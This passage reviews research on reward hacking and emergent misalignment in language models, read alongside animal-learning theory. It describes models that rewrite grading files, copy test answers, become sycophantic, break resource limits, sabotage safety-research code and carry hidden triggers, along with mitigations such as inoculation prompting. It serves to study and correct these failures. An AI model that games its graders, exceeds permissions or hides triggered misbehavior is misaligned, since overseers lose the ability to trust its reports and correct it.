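The second of these is the model that nearly always rewrote the checking file in the game. On HumanEval, the typical hack was to copy expected answers from the visible tests, so what carried over was more general than the original trick. When the researchers reduced the reward for detected cheating in the game, cheating on HumanEval fell from 38% to as little as 15%, so most of the increase depended on the reward for cheating. This counts against the milder explanation that so much training on an arithmetic game made the models worse at programming, which led them to copy answers instead. It is not known whether the cheating would spread beyond programming.

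Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, report that learned exploits spread between less similar tasks. They trained a model to exploit a reward model, a network that predicts which answers people will prefer, while evading an exploit detector. Training only on cheating in programming tasks raised sycophancy, the rate at which the model gave up a correct answer when a user disagreed, from 36.2% to 58.7%. Training on sycophancy raised cheating on programming tasks from 4.2% to 28.3%.

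These comparisons are with a model that had received no reinforcement learning, so some of the increase might come from reinforcement learning in general. The study doesn't include a model trained with a sound reward to rule this out. The researchers also trained their model specifically to find exploits and hide them, which is a much stronger training signal than a few accidental errors would provide.

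Beigi and colleagues also report a result that is hard to explain by similarity alone. They trained detectors on one kind of exploit and tested them on others, scoring them on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Detectors transferred fairly well between sycophancy and a bias toward long answers (0.75 to 0.77), but poorly when cheating on programming was involved (0.55 to 0.62). So programming exploits looked unlike the other two inside the reward model, yet training on them had the strongest effect on other kinds of exploit. However, the reward model may represent these answers differently from the model that writes them, and the prediction is about the model that writes them.

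IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes similar results from a study presented at a machine learning conference in Seoul. Pin-Yu Chen's team let models learn exploits in four games, including one in which a model grades its own answers and is rarely audited. Learning one exploit generally carried over to others, and it helped models discover new ones faster. Models that learned by imitating a cheater also cheated more. IBM's account gives no rates, so the size of these effects is hard to compare with the others.

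A rewarded quirk does not always spread to other tasks, though. The cheating that Khursheed and colleagues studied increased sharply on only one of their three tests. One of the other two used tasks from School of Reward Hacks, a dataset that Taylor and colleagues published in 2025. The model had learned in programming environments where it could take many steps, but these tasks require a single answer and have an openly stated grading flaw, such as scoring a thank-you note by how many times it uses phrases like "grateful". The model already exploited such flaws often before this training, so there may have been less room for an increase.

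Taylor and colleagues built their dataset to study whether learning harmless exploits leads to serious misbehavior. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports that training on demonstrations of such low-stakes exploits led models to exploit new environments in new ways, and in some cases to misbehave more broadly. Khalifa and colleagues describe a related finding by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in which Claude models that had learned to exploit coding tasks later cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged code meant for safety research.

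### Why a broad lesson can be easier to learn

Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly in many unrelated situations. This is surprising because a model trained on bad financial advice could fit its training data just as well by learning to give bad advice only about money. Experts surveyed before the first results were published failed to predict them.

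Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) compared the broad and narrow solutions in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*. They found that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets developed the same internal direction for general misalignment, a pattern of activity that researchers can strengthen or weaken to change how badly the model behaves. The narrow solution also has a direction, but the models learned it only when the researchers added a penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another.

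The broad solution fit the training examples better than the narrow one, withstood small random disturbances better, and had more influence on the model's predictions for the kind of text from which it first learned language. The model may have already learned a general distinction between good and bad advisers from that text. If so, training toward the broad solution only has to push the model toward the bad ones, while the narrow solution also has to represent the condition "only when the subject is money".

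Animal research has a partial parallel. The pitch of the tone didn't affect how much Jenkins and Harrison's pigeons pecked when they were trained without contrast. Likewise, training a model on bad financial advice, without any good advice on other subjects, doesn't teach it that the subject matters. This parallel explains why the narrow solution has no advantage, but not why a model that gives bad advice about money should also, say, express contempt for people. That seems to depend on concepts the model had before this training.

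If the same holds for reward errors, rewarding a model for special-casing a prime test may more easily teach it to cheat in general than to cheat only when tests are contradictory. This is an inference, because Soligo and colleagues studied fine-tuning on harmful examples. Reinforcement learning also can't strengthen a trick until the model has found it, and tasks without reward errors in the same run reward honest work.

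*An Emergent Mirage* (2026), however, reports that the misalignment produced by narrow fine-tuning was very sensitive to minor features of the training examples. A few good examples at first seemed to undo the damage almost immediately, but most of this effect depended on the lengths of the answers. Once the researchers equalized those lengths, the models could switch repeatedly between good and bad behavior. The researchers also found little evidence of stable internal signs of misalignment, which conflicts with the shared direction found by Soligo and colleagues. A measurement of how far a quirk spreads may therefore partly reflect minor features such as answer length.

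### Do automatic quirks spread less?

The animal research also suggested that an automatic quirk should stay closer to the prompt where it was rewarded than one that depends on what the model is trying to achieve. Testing this requires measuring, in the same models, whether a quirk depends on the result it brings and how far it spreads. No published experiment seems to have measured both, so the prediction is untested.

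The nearest thing is a method from Apollo Research and OpenAI for finding "reward seekers", models that pursue whatever produces their reward. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) explains that researchers write documents stating what the model's grader favors and what another authority, such as users or the law, favors. They train the model on these documents at different points in its reinforcement learning, then check which authority it follows. This resembles outcome devaluation, since it changes what the model has learned about which behavior is rewarded and then checks whether its behavior changes. Apollo Research and OpenAI detected reward seeking this way, but vigji did not find the effect when trying the method on Olmo 3, an open model. The method does not test whether a model's quirks are local.

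The other experiments don't settle whether the cheating was habitual. Zhao and colleagues' programming model kept cheating after it was instructed not to, which looks like a habit. Its cheating was also broad, which would contradict the prediction if it was a habit. But the instruction didn't change the reward for cheating, so a model acting to pass the tests might have ignored it too. The behavior of the models trained on the arithmetic game suggests something more flexible than habit, because a fixed routine for rewriting a checking file couldn't have produced copied answers on HumanEval. However, a general tendency to take shortcuts could also be automatic.

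A proper test could start with models that learned the same exploit under the same prompt but received different amounts of reward for it, like the moderately and extensively trained rats. Researchers would measure how often each model cheats under other prompts. They would then apply the equivalent of outcome devaluation and check whether the models that keep cheating are the ones whose cheating was more confined to the original prompt.

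## Does corrective training remove a bad behavior or tie it to cues?

Developers who discover a quirk usually try to train it away. The animal experiments suggest that this may only suppress the quirk, and that it is most likely to return in the context where training first rewarded it. Researchers have tried several kinds of correction on misbehaving language models, then tested the models with and without cues from the bad training.

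### Well behaved in chat

The 2025 study of Claude models by MacDiarmid and colleagues comes closest to correcting a real reward error. The models had learned to exploit coding environments from Anthropic's own training and had begun to misbehave more widely. The researchers then gave them a common kind of safety training called reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's preferences between answers determine the reward. The prompts in this training resembled ordinary chat.

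According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), this training reduced misbehavior to zero in chat-like tests. But on agentic tasks, where a model uses tools over many steps, up to 70% of the earlier misbehavior remained. A developer who tested only in chat would have concluded that the correction had worked.

The 70% figure comes from the evaluations where the most misbehavior survived, so it isn't an average. Still, the models learned to cheat in one kind of setting and were corrected in another, and the correction did not fully carry over.

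### Bad examples among good ones

Developers don't always correct a model in a separate stage. Tasks with reward errors are usually mixed with many sound tasks, and the good examples might prevent the bad ones from doing much harm.

Dubiński and colleagues tested this with supervised fine-tuning, not rewards. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4o on recipes in which every fish dish contained something poisonous, such as oleander leaves, and every other dish was safe. When fish dishes made up 20% of the recipes, the model gave no misaligned answers to general questions unrelated to cooking or the sea. But 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a bored user mentioned a fishing trip instead of a road trip, and 4.3% were misaligned when a user wanted to make quick money in the maritime industry.

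The researchers call this conditional misalignment, which is emergent misalignment that appears only when a prompt contains cues from the bad training examples. The misalignment was less confined to such prompts in GPT-4.1, which misbehaved on several ordinary questions even when only 10% of the recipes were poisonous.

In another experiment, researchers trained models on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. They then asked the models eight open-ended questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world. In some tests they added a system prompt telling the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string.

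| Model | Misaligned answers without the coding prompt | With the prompt, after 20% insecure code | With the prompt, after 90% insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

The figures without the prompt cover every mixture up to 90% insecure code, so replacing a tenth of the insecure code with good conversations was enough to make GPT-4o look almost completely aligned without the prompt. But with the coding prompt, it misbehaved nearly as often after training on 20% insecure code as after training on 90%. On some questions it misbehaved less when the share of insecure code was higher, and additional training runs suggest that this was not noise.

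The good conversations did much more to limit where the misalignment appeared than to reduce it under the cue. This kind of mixing also isn't meant to remove the behavior in the bad examples. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) compared several methods for preventing broad misalignment, and mixing in good data was the only one that consistently left the narrow bad behavior at about its original level on all four datasets.

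### Is it the cue or just a longer prompt?

A coding prompt adds text as well as a cue, so some of the gap between prompts with and without cues could come from their length. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* found that lengthening the test prompts substantially changed how much misalignment the standard questions detected in two sizes of Qwen model. The study attributes much of the disagreement over whether mixing works to this effect of prompt length.

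Length doesn't explain the recipe results very well, because "a fishing trip" is about as long as "a road trip". Mai and Kaczér (2026) ran a better-controlled experiment in *ContextLift*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on bad advice about security, law or medicine, and added one generic example of good behavior for every five examples of bad advice. They then put a sentence about the user's situation before each general question. The sentence either concerned the subject of the bad advice or described something unrelated from everyday life.

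| Subject of the bad advice | No added sentence | Everyday sentence | Sentence about the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 1.9% | 1.1% | 18.9% |
| Law | 2.9% | 1.7% | 41.9% |
| Medicine | 5.6% | 11.7% | 58.2% |

The everyday sentence also lengthened the prompt, but its effect was much smaller. Another possibility is that a sentence about a legal problem turns the question into a request for legal advice, which the model had learned to answer badly. Mai and Kaczér checked this by excluding prompts that readers could read as requests for advice on the subject. The rates fell only a little, to 17.0%, 35.9% and 52.4%.

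Their explanation is that the subject appeared only with bad answers during training. The generic good examples never paired the subject with a good answer, so they did nothing to break that association. When Mai and Kaczér put sentences from the bad-advice prompts in front of half the good examples, the rates with a cue fell to 2.6%, 6.1% and 12.8%. The models still gave bad advice when users asked about the subject itself.

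### Mixing under reinforcement learning

These models learned by imitation, but Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, studied mixed training with rewards. In one task, a small Qwen model completes computing jobs partly by sending requests to an outside service, and the instructions limit how many it may send. Exceeding the limit gets more real work done and so earns more reward. This is a reward error because the reward, though it measures the work correctly, doesn't account for the limit.

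Shen varied the share of training tasks that had a limit worth breaking. In the other tasks, the model had permission to send more requests. When the first kind made up 25% of training, the model profited from breaking the limit in 18.8% of test attempts, compared with 81.3% when they made up all of it. But the other tasks only delayed the problem, since the rate rose to 97.9% with further training on the 25% mixture.

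This result looks less favorable to mixing than the experiments with code, but the ordinary tasks did not provide the same kind of contrast. They also rewarded heavy use of the service, though with permission, so nothing in the reward taught the model to hold back. In the other experiments, the good conversations directly demonstrated good answers. Many sound tasks may therefore do little to contain a reward error if they reward the same action.

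### Correcting the model afterwards

Correction usually means further training after the bad behavior has developed. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o first on insecure code alone, then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples of good conversation. After 10,000 examples, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. With the coding prompt, the rate was 0.41%, about ten times as high.

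The rate is still tiny. The researchers asked eight questions 100 times each in three training runs, so 0.41% is about ten misaligned answers out of 2,400, compared with about one without the prompt. GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers before the bad training, so some effect of that training had survived the correction. But training on mixtures with 90% insecure code had produced a rate of 25.0% under the same prompt, about sixty times as high.

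The small difference is probably real. Misalignment under coding cues also persisted after later training in GPT-4.1 and in DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model that received up to about 43,000 good examples. It persisted after training on a different set of good conversations too. Other coding cues, such as a note that the user was a professional Python programmer, also brought out more misalignment than the plain questions did.

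The difference between mixing and later correction fits what happened to Walther's agents, which lost the old behavior when they stored too few experiences from the first context. A mixture keeps showing the model insecure code, while a separate correction stage does not. This is an inference from two very different kinds of experiment. If it is right, a long enough correction would leave little of the bad behavior.

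The Claude result doesn't fit that prediction well, because the chat training was also a separate stage, yet much more misbehavior remained afterward. The experiments differed in many ways, including the models, the amount of training and the tests. The Claude models had also learned to cheat through reinforcement learning, while GPT-4o had imitated examples. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so the reason for the difference is unknown.

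Deliberately implanted behaviors can also be hard to remove. Dubiński and colleagues cite Hubinger and colleagues (2024), who trained models to misbehave in response to a trigger. Under some conditions, that behavior persisted through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and training on prompts designed to expose it.

Shen took a model that had learned from reward to break the rules and continued training it on the same kinds of task, with a penalty for any violation. The model then broke the rules for profit less often than a copy that continued training without the penalty, but it did not stop. Training with the penalty from the beginning worked well. In the task with the outside service, a model trained this way broke the rules for profit in none of 48 attempts, compared with 70.8% for a model trained without the penalty and 12.5% before any of this training.

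### When good examples strengthen the effect

So far, the good examples have at least reduced misbehavior on ordinary prompts. In *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), the good examples also created an effect that the bad examples alone barely produced.

In one experiment, researchers wrote prompts that began with the user name Michael and asked for the name of a bird. The example answers were outdated names from an 1838 book by John James Audubon. Training on such answers can lead a model to adopt a 19th-century persona that also appears in conversations about other things. The clean examples made the same request under the names James or Alice, and answered with birds from the same book whose names are still in use.

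After training on 600 of the old names alone, Qwen3-8B showed the 19th-century persona in 8.1% of its answers to general questions from Michael. When the researchers added 20,000 clean examples, the rate rose to 71.9% for Michael but stayed low for users with other names. The researchers found that the model judging the answers detected the persona too often, so the rates may be too high, but this error alone would not explain such a large difference between the two trained models.

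The researchers got a similar result with a small network that classifies handwritten digits. They added a white patch to the corner of 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labeled them all as 7. The network quickly learned to call those digits 7 when they had the patch. The researchers also tested whether the patch would affect 5, 6, 8 and 9, which had never had it in training.

| Extra training images | Patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s classified as 7 |
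|---|---|
| None | 9.8% |
| 9,000 images of 0 to 4, without the patch and correctly labeled | 60.5% |
| 9,000 images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, without the patch and correctly labeled | 6.2% |

The last row shows that extra data was not enough, and that the clean images had to show the same digits as the bad ones, without the patch. The bird-name results followed the same pattern. Modern names for the same species strengthened the effect most, names for different species less, and general instruction data not at all.

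The researchers also tried reward-hacking examples with a system prompt that told the model its only goal was to pass the grading script. This is a form of inoculation prompting, in which training prompts request the bad behavior so that the model will not show it unless asked. Under that prompt, at most 6.7% of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned after training on the bad examples alone, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model. After training on a mixture with 20% bad examples, the figure reached 15.7%.

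### How contrast moves the blame

Clarke and colleagues explain these results with a simple regression model that has one weight for the task, such as naming a bird, and one for the trigger, such as the name Michael. The bad examples contain both, so the two weights together must account for the trait. Clean examples contain the task without the trait, which lowers the task's weight.

A penalty keeps both weights small. The researchers assume that it is much smaller for the task, because the task affects the whole request and answer while the trigger is only a name. They then calculate how much of the trait appears in a general question that contains the trigger but not the task:

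L = 1 / [1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀)]

L is the fraction of the trait that appears, nₚ is the number of bad examples, and n꜀ is the number of clean ones. The penalties on the task and the trigger are a and c, and q measures how closely the clean examples match the task, from 0 to 1. With the researchers' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, the formula gives:

| Bad examples | Clean examples | Match (q) | Fraction of the trait (L) |
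|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | – | 0.03 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 1 | 0.76 |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 1 | 0.06 |

Without clean examples, the data don't show whether the task or the trigger is responsible for the behavior, so the penalties determine how much weight each gets. The task's weight ends up 30 times as large as the trigger's (1,500/50), and a question from Michael about something else brings out almost none of the behavior. When matching clean examples are added, putting the weight on the task fits the data poorly, so the weight moves to the trigger.

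This is nearly the same calculation as the earlier example with a light and a chamber, in which presenting the light elsewhere without reward moved all of its strength to the chamber. Clarke and colleagues write that their clean examples play a role similar to presenting one cue without the outcome in the Rescorla-Wagner model.

In the earlier example, how much of the behavior would appear when the light came on somewhere else depended on the light's strength. Clarke and colleagues measured the trigger's effect in an unrelated task, which depends on the trigger's strength. Contrast lowers the light's strength and raises the trigger's. It can make a quirk rarer in most situations while also making the original context bring it out in tasks where it never appeared before.

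The regression formula doesn't explain some results. In another experiment, the bad examples were lists of numbers written by a copy of the model told to speak only German. With 50,000 or more of these lists and no clean examples, a small Gemma model learned to answer Michael in German, although the formula predicts almost no effect without clean data. The formula also leaves out the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights, which made a large difference.

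### Cues that work without contrast

*Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (Saxena, 2026) provides stronger evidence that contrast isn't always necessary. Saxena fine-tuned three models only on harmful medical advice. Every request ended with an instruction to put the answer between start and end tags, and every harmful answer used the tags.

The models then answered general questions. With the instruction, 12.2% to 22.8% of their answers were misaligned, compared with at most 1.0% without it. Adding harmless medical examples without the instruction to the training data changed these rates little, to 11.8% to 21.8% with the instruction and 0.2% to 0.5% without it. The misalignment was tied to the cue whether or not training included harmless examples.

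The cue didn't have to be exact. In one model, rewording the instruction about tags cut the rate of misaligned answers from 21.8% to about 10% or 11%. In another, the training requests included an instruction to begin the answer with "it looks like a duck". The model later gave misaligned answers 17.5% of the time with that instruction, and 23.8% of the time when the phrase was changed to "it quacks like a duck".

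This may not contradict Clarke and colleagues' findings, because the models in both studies had already learned to be helpful assistants. Much of that earlier training paired good answers with requests that lacked the instruction in Saxena's harmful examples, which could have provided the contrast. Earlier experience may also explain why color affected the pigeons' pecking without any contrast in the experiment.

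The instruction about tags was probably also a much more noticeable cue than the name Michael, because it changed the form of every answer. In the regression model, a more noticeable trigger has a smaller penalty, so it gains weight even without clean examples. Both explanations are inferences that Saxena did not test.

Saxena's results with financial advice were less clear-cut. Without the instruction, 6.25% to 16.25% of answers were still misaligned, compared with 21.25% to 40% with it. Saxena suggests that the model can't separate financial ideas because they are too common in general knowledge, but people also discuss medicine in many contexts, so this doesn't explain much. When Clarke and colleagues trained a model on risky financial advice, it became misaligned on every prompt. When they added a trigger to those examples and mixed in general instruction data, the misalignment appeared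 only with the trigger. So the need for contrast may depend on the subject and the cue.

### How closely does this resemble renewal?

The return of misalignment under a coding prompt looks like ABA renewal. The model learns the bad behavior while writing code (A), is corrected in ordinary conversation (B), and misbehaves again when a prompt brings back the coding context (A). The Claude models fit the same pattern, with agentic work as A and chat as B. The comparison with renewal is an inference. Dubiński and colleagues compare conditional misalignment to a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a trigger activates.

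Only the experiments with a separate correction stage fit the ABA renewal design. When good and bad examples are mixed in one training run, the bad behavior is never extinguished, so a later effect of the cue can't be renewal. These mixing experiments are closer to contrast training in animals, which ties a behavior to its cue from the start. Most of the large effects come from mixing, so the evidence for ABA renewal is mainly a 0.41% rate in one study and an effect of up to 70% in another.

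The ten-to-one ratio in GPT-4o could mislead because it reflects a change from almost never showing the behavior to showing it very rarely. Rats in the Vermont laboratory's ABA group also pressed more than ten times as much in the original chamber as in the extinction chamber, but they had returned to pressing frequently.

The correction also differed from extinction, in which a rat in chamber B presses the lever and gets nothing. GPT-4o imitated good answers rather than trying misaligned ones and finding that they no longer worked. This is more like teaching a rat to do something else. Since the good conversations contained no insecure code, they may never have affected the model's coding behavior. The same ambiguity makes ABA renewal in rats hard to interpret.

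An ABC test would avoid this problem because it uses a new context. The other coding cues that Dubiński and colleagues tried don't provide one, since they all resemble the original training. The closest to an ABC test is Mai and Kaczér's everyday sentence, which was unrelated to both the bad advice and the good examples. It did not increase misalignment after training on bad security or legal advice. After training on bad medical advice, the misalignment rate was 11.7% with the sentence and 5.6% without it, which is the kind of increase that ABC renewal would produce.

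However, that experiment also mixed the good and bad examples. The tests without an added sentence included differently formatted versions of the questions, so the two figures are not perfectly comparable. Some of the bad-advice prompts also began by describing the user's situation, so any such description could have served as a weak reminder of the training.

None of these studies includes an AAB test, in which training and correction take place in one context and testing in another. Shen's study comes closest, because it applied the penalty to the same kinds of task in which the model had learned to break the rules. But its comparison after the correction covers only those tasks. Testing the corrected model under new system prompts or in different kinds of work would complete the design.

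### Why the correction spreads so far

Extinction in rats is mostly limited to the context where it took place. In the language models, correction usually worked across a wide range of ordinary prompts, and the bad behavior that remained was tied to cues from the bad training. After training on 10,000 good conversations, GPT-4o was close to fully aligned, even under a coding prompt that those conversations had not included.

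This may depend partly on what counts as ordinary. The standard test questions are conversational, like the examples used for correction, so a model that behaves well on them has done so in context B, where a rat also stops pressing. The correction examples also covered many topics, whereas a rat usually goes through extinction in a single chamber.

Another possible explanation is the order of learning. GPT-4o had learned to be a good assistant before anyone trained it on insecure code, so in Bouton's theory good behavior would be the general rule and misalignment the exception. Corrective training would then only need to restore behavior the model had already learned.

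This fits both the wide reach of the correction and the narrow range of cases where the bad behavior remained. But it conflicts with Nelson (2009), which found that relearned behavior in rats depended on context.

Good behavior learned through rewards can also carry over to new kinds of task. Shen trained a model with a penalty for exceeding its permissions on two kinds of resource task, then tested it on a process for releasing finished work in which the rules for evidence and approval changed partway through. The model completed 89.1% of attempts without a violation, compared with 53.1% for a model trained without the penalty, and both models did all the required work. However, the test did not include a context chosen to bring back a corrected behavior.

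Faster relearning would be another sign that a correction had left the old behavior partly intact. In *An Emergent Mirage*, a second round of training on bad financial advice could make a corrected model misaligned again once good and bad answers had similar lengths. But the experiment doesn't establish whether the model relearned the behavior faster than it first learned it.

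## What reduces the return or spread of an unwanted behavior?

Psychologists and therapists have looked for ways to make extinction hold outside the place where it happened, and several of their methods work some of the time. AI developers can also try to keep a quirk from spreading while the model is still learning it.

### Making extinction last

One method is to carry out extinction in several places. In the Rescorla-Wagner account, the extinction chamber becomes a safety signal and so protects part of the original learning. Several chambers protect it less, because each one is present on only some trials while the tone is present on all of them. In the earlier example, the tone began extinction with a weight of 0.8. If the tone and the chambers are equally noticeable, extinction in n chambers leaves the tone with a weight of

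w = 0.8 / (n + 1)

The tone keeps a value of 0.4 after extinction in one chamber but only 0.2 after extinction in three, so fear in a new place should be half as strong after extinction in three chambers as after extinction in one.

Gunther, Denniston and Miller (1998), in *Conducting exposure treatment in multiple contexts can prevent relapse*, reported that this treatment worked in rats. But varying the context of the original training also strengthened what the rats had first learned. Rats that had learned about a signal in several contexts responded to it more in a neutral context than rats that had learned about it in one. Chao and McConnell cite similar findings for rewarded actions. By analogy, a quirk rewarded in several faulty AI training environments may be harder to correct than one rewarded in a single environment.

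In 2006, Bouton and three colleagues reported that extinction in several contexts does not necessarily make relapse less likely. A newer study with mice, *Multiple-context extinction strengthens fear suppression through hippocampal dopamine D2R-dependent memory updating*, had a more favorable result. The mice had three pairings of a signal with shock on each of two days, then three days of extinction in either one context or several. By the third day of extinction, the mice that had been in several contexts froze less. However, less fear at the end of extinction doesn't guarantee less renewal later.

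Another method is to remind the animal of extinction with a cue from the context where extinction took place. In Bouton's theory, the cue should help the animal recall extinction elsewhere. Brooks and Bouton (1994), in *A Retrieval Cue for Extinction Attenuates Response Recovery*, found that such a cue weakened renewal when rats returned to the chamber where they were first conditioned.

The cue might work only because it has become a safety signal. *Reminder Cues Modulate the Renewal Effect in Human Predictive Learning* describes an experiment that controlled for this by having the outcome follow each of two reminders half the time. People saw one reminder during the original learning and the other during extinction. ABC renewal appeared with the reminder of the original learning but not with the reminder of extinction. Gámez, Rojas-Iturria and Bernal-Gamboa (2025), in *The impact of an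 extinction reminder on AAB renewal*, found that a reminder also reduced AAB renewal in students, but that the effect depended on how closely the students associated the reminder with extinction.

Reminders have been less successful against fear in people. In *Extinction cues do not reduce recovery of extinguished conditioned fear in humans*, participants learned that geometric shapes predicted a small electric shock. The researchers measured how much participants expected the shock and how much they sweated, both immediately after extinction and 48 hours later. The extinction cue did not reduce the return of fear.

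Experimenters can also continue extinction long after the behavior has stopped. This eliminated AAB renewal of fear in Tamai and Nakajima's experiment, but fear can survive extensive extinction. In *Using Extinction-Renewal to Circumvent the Memory Strength Boundary Condition*, rats received ten pairings of a tone with shock, followed by eight days of extinction. The experimenters then played the tone in a new context to reactivate the fear memory and injected some of the rats with midazolam, a sedative, to disrupt it. This procedure assumes that the fear memory had survived the eight days of extinction.

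Therapists often add rewards for an alternative behavior, which gives the patient another way to get what the problem behavior used to provide. Muething and Aggarwal studied treatments that did this, and problem behavior still often increased when the context changed. If the rewards for the alternative stop, the old behavior can also return without a change of context, which psychologists call resurgence.

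### Protecting the default persona

Zhao and colleagues' explanation of why quirks spread also suggests a way to contain them. If a quirk spreads because training changes the model's default persona, then penalizing changes to that persona should limit the spread. Zhao and colleagues call this persona-preserving regularization. In reinforcement learning, it adds a second term to the loss, the quantity that training tries to minimize:

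L = L_RL(training prompt) + w · E[D_KL(f_θ ‖ f₀), no system prompt]

Here f_θ is the model in training, f₀ is a frozen copy of the original model, and E is an average over problems and answers. The procedure works like this:

1. The model attempts problems under the training prompt, and the grader's scores determine the ordinary loss, L_RL.
2. The model also answers problems with no system prompt.
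3. At each step of those answers, the procedure compares the probabilities that f_θ and f₀ assign to the possible next words.
4. It multiplies the average difference by a weight, w, and adds the result to the loss. Zhao and colleagues used a weight of 0.05.

The difference in the third step is the KL divergence, D_KL = Σ p · log(p/q), where p is the new probability of each option and q is the original one. It is largest when the new model often does something the original almost never did. Suppose the original model used an exploit in 0.01% of its answers and the new model uses it in 50%. If the only two options are using the exploit and not using it, the divergence is about 3.9. Raising the use of a sound method from 40% to 60% gives a divergence of only 0.08. The penalty therefore discourages new exploits much more than moderate shifts between methods the model already used.

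Zhao and colleagues tested this on their programming problems with the faulty grader. They compared it with the standard penalty, which limits how far the model departs from its original behavior under the training prompt, and with inoculation prompting. The table gives the average share of correct programs under four test prompts and the lowest and highest cheating rates.

| Training method | Correct programs | Cheating |
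|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 39.5% | 0% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 44.0% | 41.8–54.7% |
| With the standard penalty | 40.3% | 0% |
| With inoculation prompting | 39.1% | 23.3–45.1% |
| With persona-preserving regularization | 44.2% | 0–0.2% |

The standard penalty also stopped the cheating, but it eliminated most of the improvement in programming, probably because it limits change under the prompt where the model is supposed to improve. The differences in accuracy are small. Each method had three training runs, each tested on 150 problems, so four percentage points is about six problems per run. The difference in cheating is much clearer. A rate of 0.2% is one answer in 450.

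The new penalty applied only when there was no system prompt, but cheating also disappeared under the training prompt. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the penalty made the model less likely to try the exploit anywhere, so the faulty grader had fewer chances to reward it.

This explanation fits their results with supervised fine-tuning, where the model doesn't have to discover the trick because the examples demonstrate it. When Qwen3-4B learned to cheat from examples under the helpful-assistant prompt, the penalty largely confined the cheating to that prompt. It cut cheating under other prompts from 69.5% to 10.7%, but cheating under the training prompt rose slightly, from 69.0% to 74.2%.

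That could be dangerous if nobody knows about the quirk. Zhao and colleagues also used the penalty to make deliberate backdoors more precise. Models trained on risky financial advice gave misaligned answers about 60% to 69% of the time when the trigger was present, but the penalty cut the rate under other prompts from 27.7–49.3% to less than 5%. A developer who relies on this method should check that it prevented the exploit, since a model that learned the exploit anyway might look normal under most prompts.

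### Asking for the bad behavior

Inoculation prompting changes the training prompt instead of the loss. If the developer uses the prompt to ask the model to cheat, a model that cheats is following instructions. Training can then reinforce the cheating without making the model more likely to cheat when nobody has asked it to. The developer removes the request after training.

The method has worked well against the broader effects of reward hacking. Dubiński and colleagues report that it reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% when MacDiarmid's team tested it in reinforcement learning on Anthropic's own coding environments, and that Anthropic has started using it to train Claude. Jose and Stastny's models likewise learned to hack without much other misbehavior when the prompt described hacking as acceptable. The weaker result in the table above measures how much of the cheating itself,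 rather than other misbehavior, carried over to prompts that didn't request it.

Dubiński and colleagues looked for cues that would bring the misbehavior back. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant." The resulting models gave misaligned answers under several harmless prompts, including one that described the model as a truth-seeking AI. The same prompts did not produce misalignment in the original model or in a model trained on secure code.

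In another experiment, 90 of about 3,000 training examples asked for an unusual format and gave answers that matched Hitler's biography. A model trained on this data without inoculation claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time when asked for its name in that format. The researchers then trained ten models with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character." In nine of them, the claim almost disappeared when there was no system prompt. When the researchers restored the training prompt, the claim appeared nearly 100% of the time. It also appeared at substantial rates under "When roleplaying, be funny!" and even under "Never adopt any unexpected characters", although the rates varied greatly between models.

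The last of these prompts contains the opposite instruction to the training prompt. The models therefore seem to have responded partly to its similar wording, much as a rat might respond to a light similar to the one used in training.

Training in Anthropic's environments differed from these experiments in at least two ways that may matter. Anthropic's models learned from their own answers, and those answers included reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues tested both features by training models to give wrong answers to trivia questions, with a prompt that asked for wrong answers. Under that prompt, GPT-4.1 later gave misaligned answers to other questions 11.6% of the time if it had learned from its own answers and 21.6% of the time if it had learned from another model's. Learning from its own answers also eliminated misalignment under two similar prompts, but the same approach did not help Qwen3-32B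 in a related experiment.

Including reasoning in the training answers also helped. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 18.4% of the time after training on another model's answers without reasoning, and 3.1% of the time when those answers included full reasoning. The researchers suggest that the reasoning repeats the harmless explanation for the bad behavior, for example that the user wants a wrong answer. Part of the improvement may have come from the format, because the rate was 6.3% when they removed the reasoning but kept the tags around it.

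### Is inoculation just another kind of context?

Some researchers object that inoculation may work partly by making behavior conditional on the prompt. A sentence that accompanies every bad example can become a cue for the bad behavior, even if it isn't an instruction to behave badly. When the developer removes the sentence, the behavior becomes rarer, as a rat's conditioned behavior might in a new chamber. The homunculus message in Zhao's experiment had this effect, although it wasn't a request for bad financial advice.

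If this objection is right, inoculation should also suppress good behavior that the model learned under the same prompt. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) found that this can happen in *Don't Inoculate Everything*. They trained a model to state how confident it was, using examples written in an unwanted poetic style. The model scored 83.4 out of 100 for stating confidence after ordinary training, but 67.9 after training with a prompt that requested poetic prose. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Joseph Bejjani also found that the inoculation prompts that best prevented misalignment were the strongest triggers for it when they reappeared. A useful control in such experiments is a prompt that is equally consistent but unrelated to the behavior.

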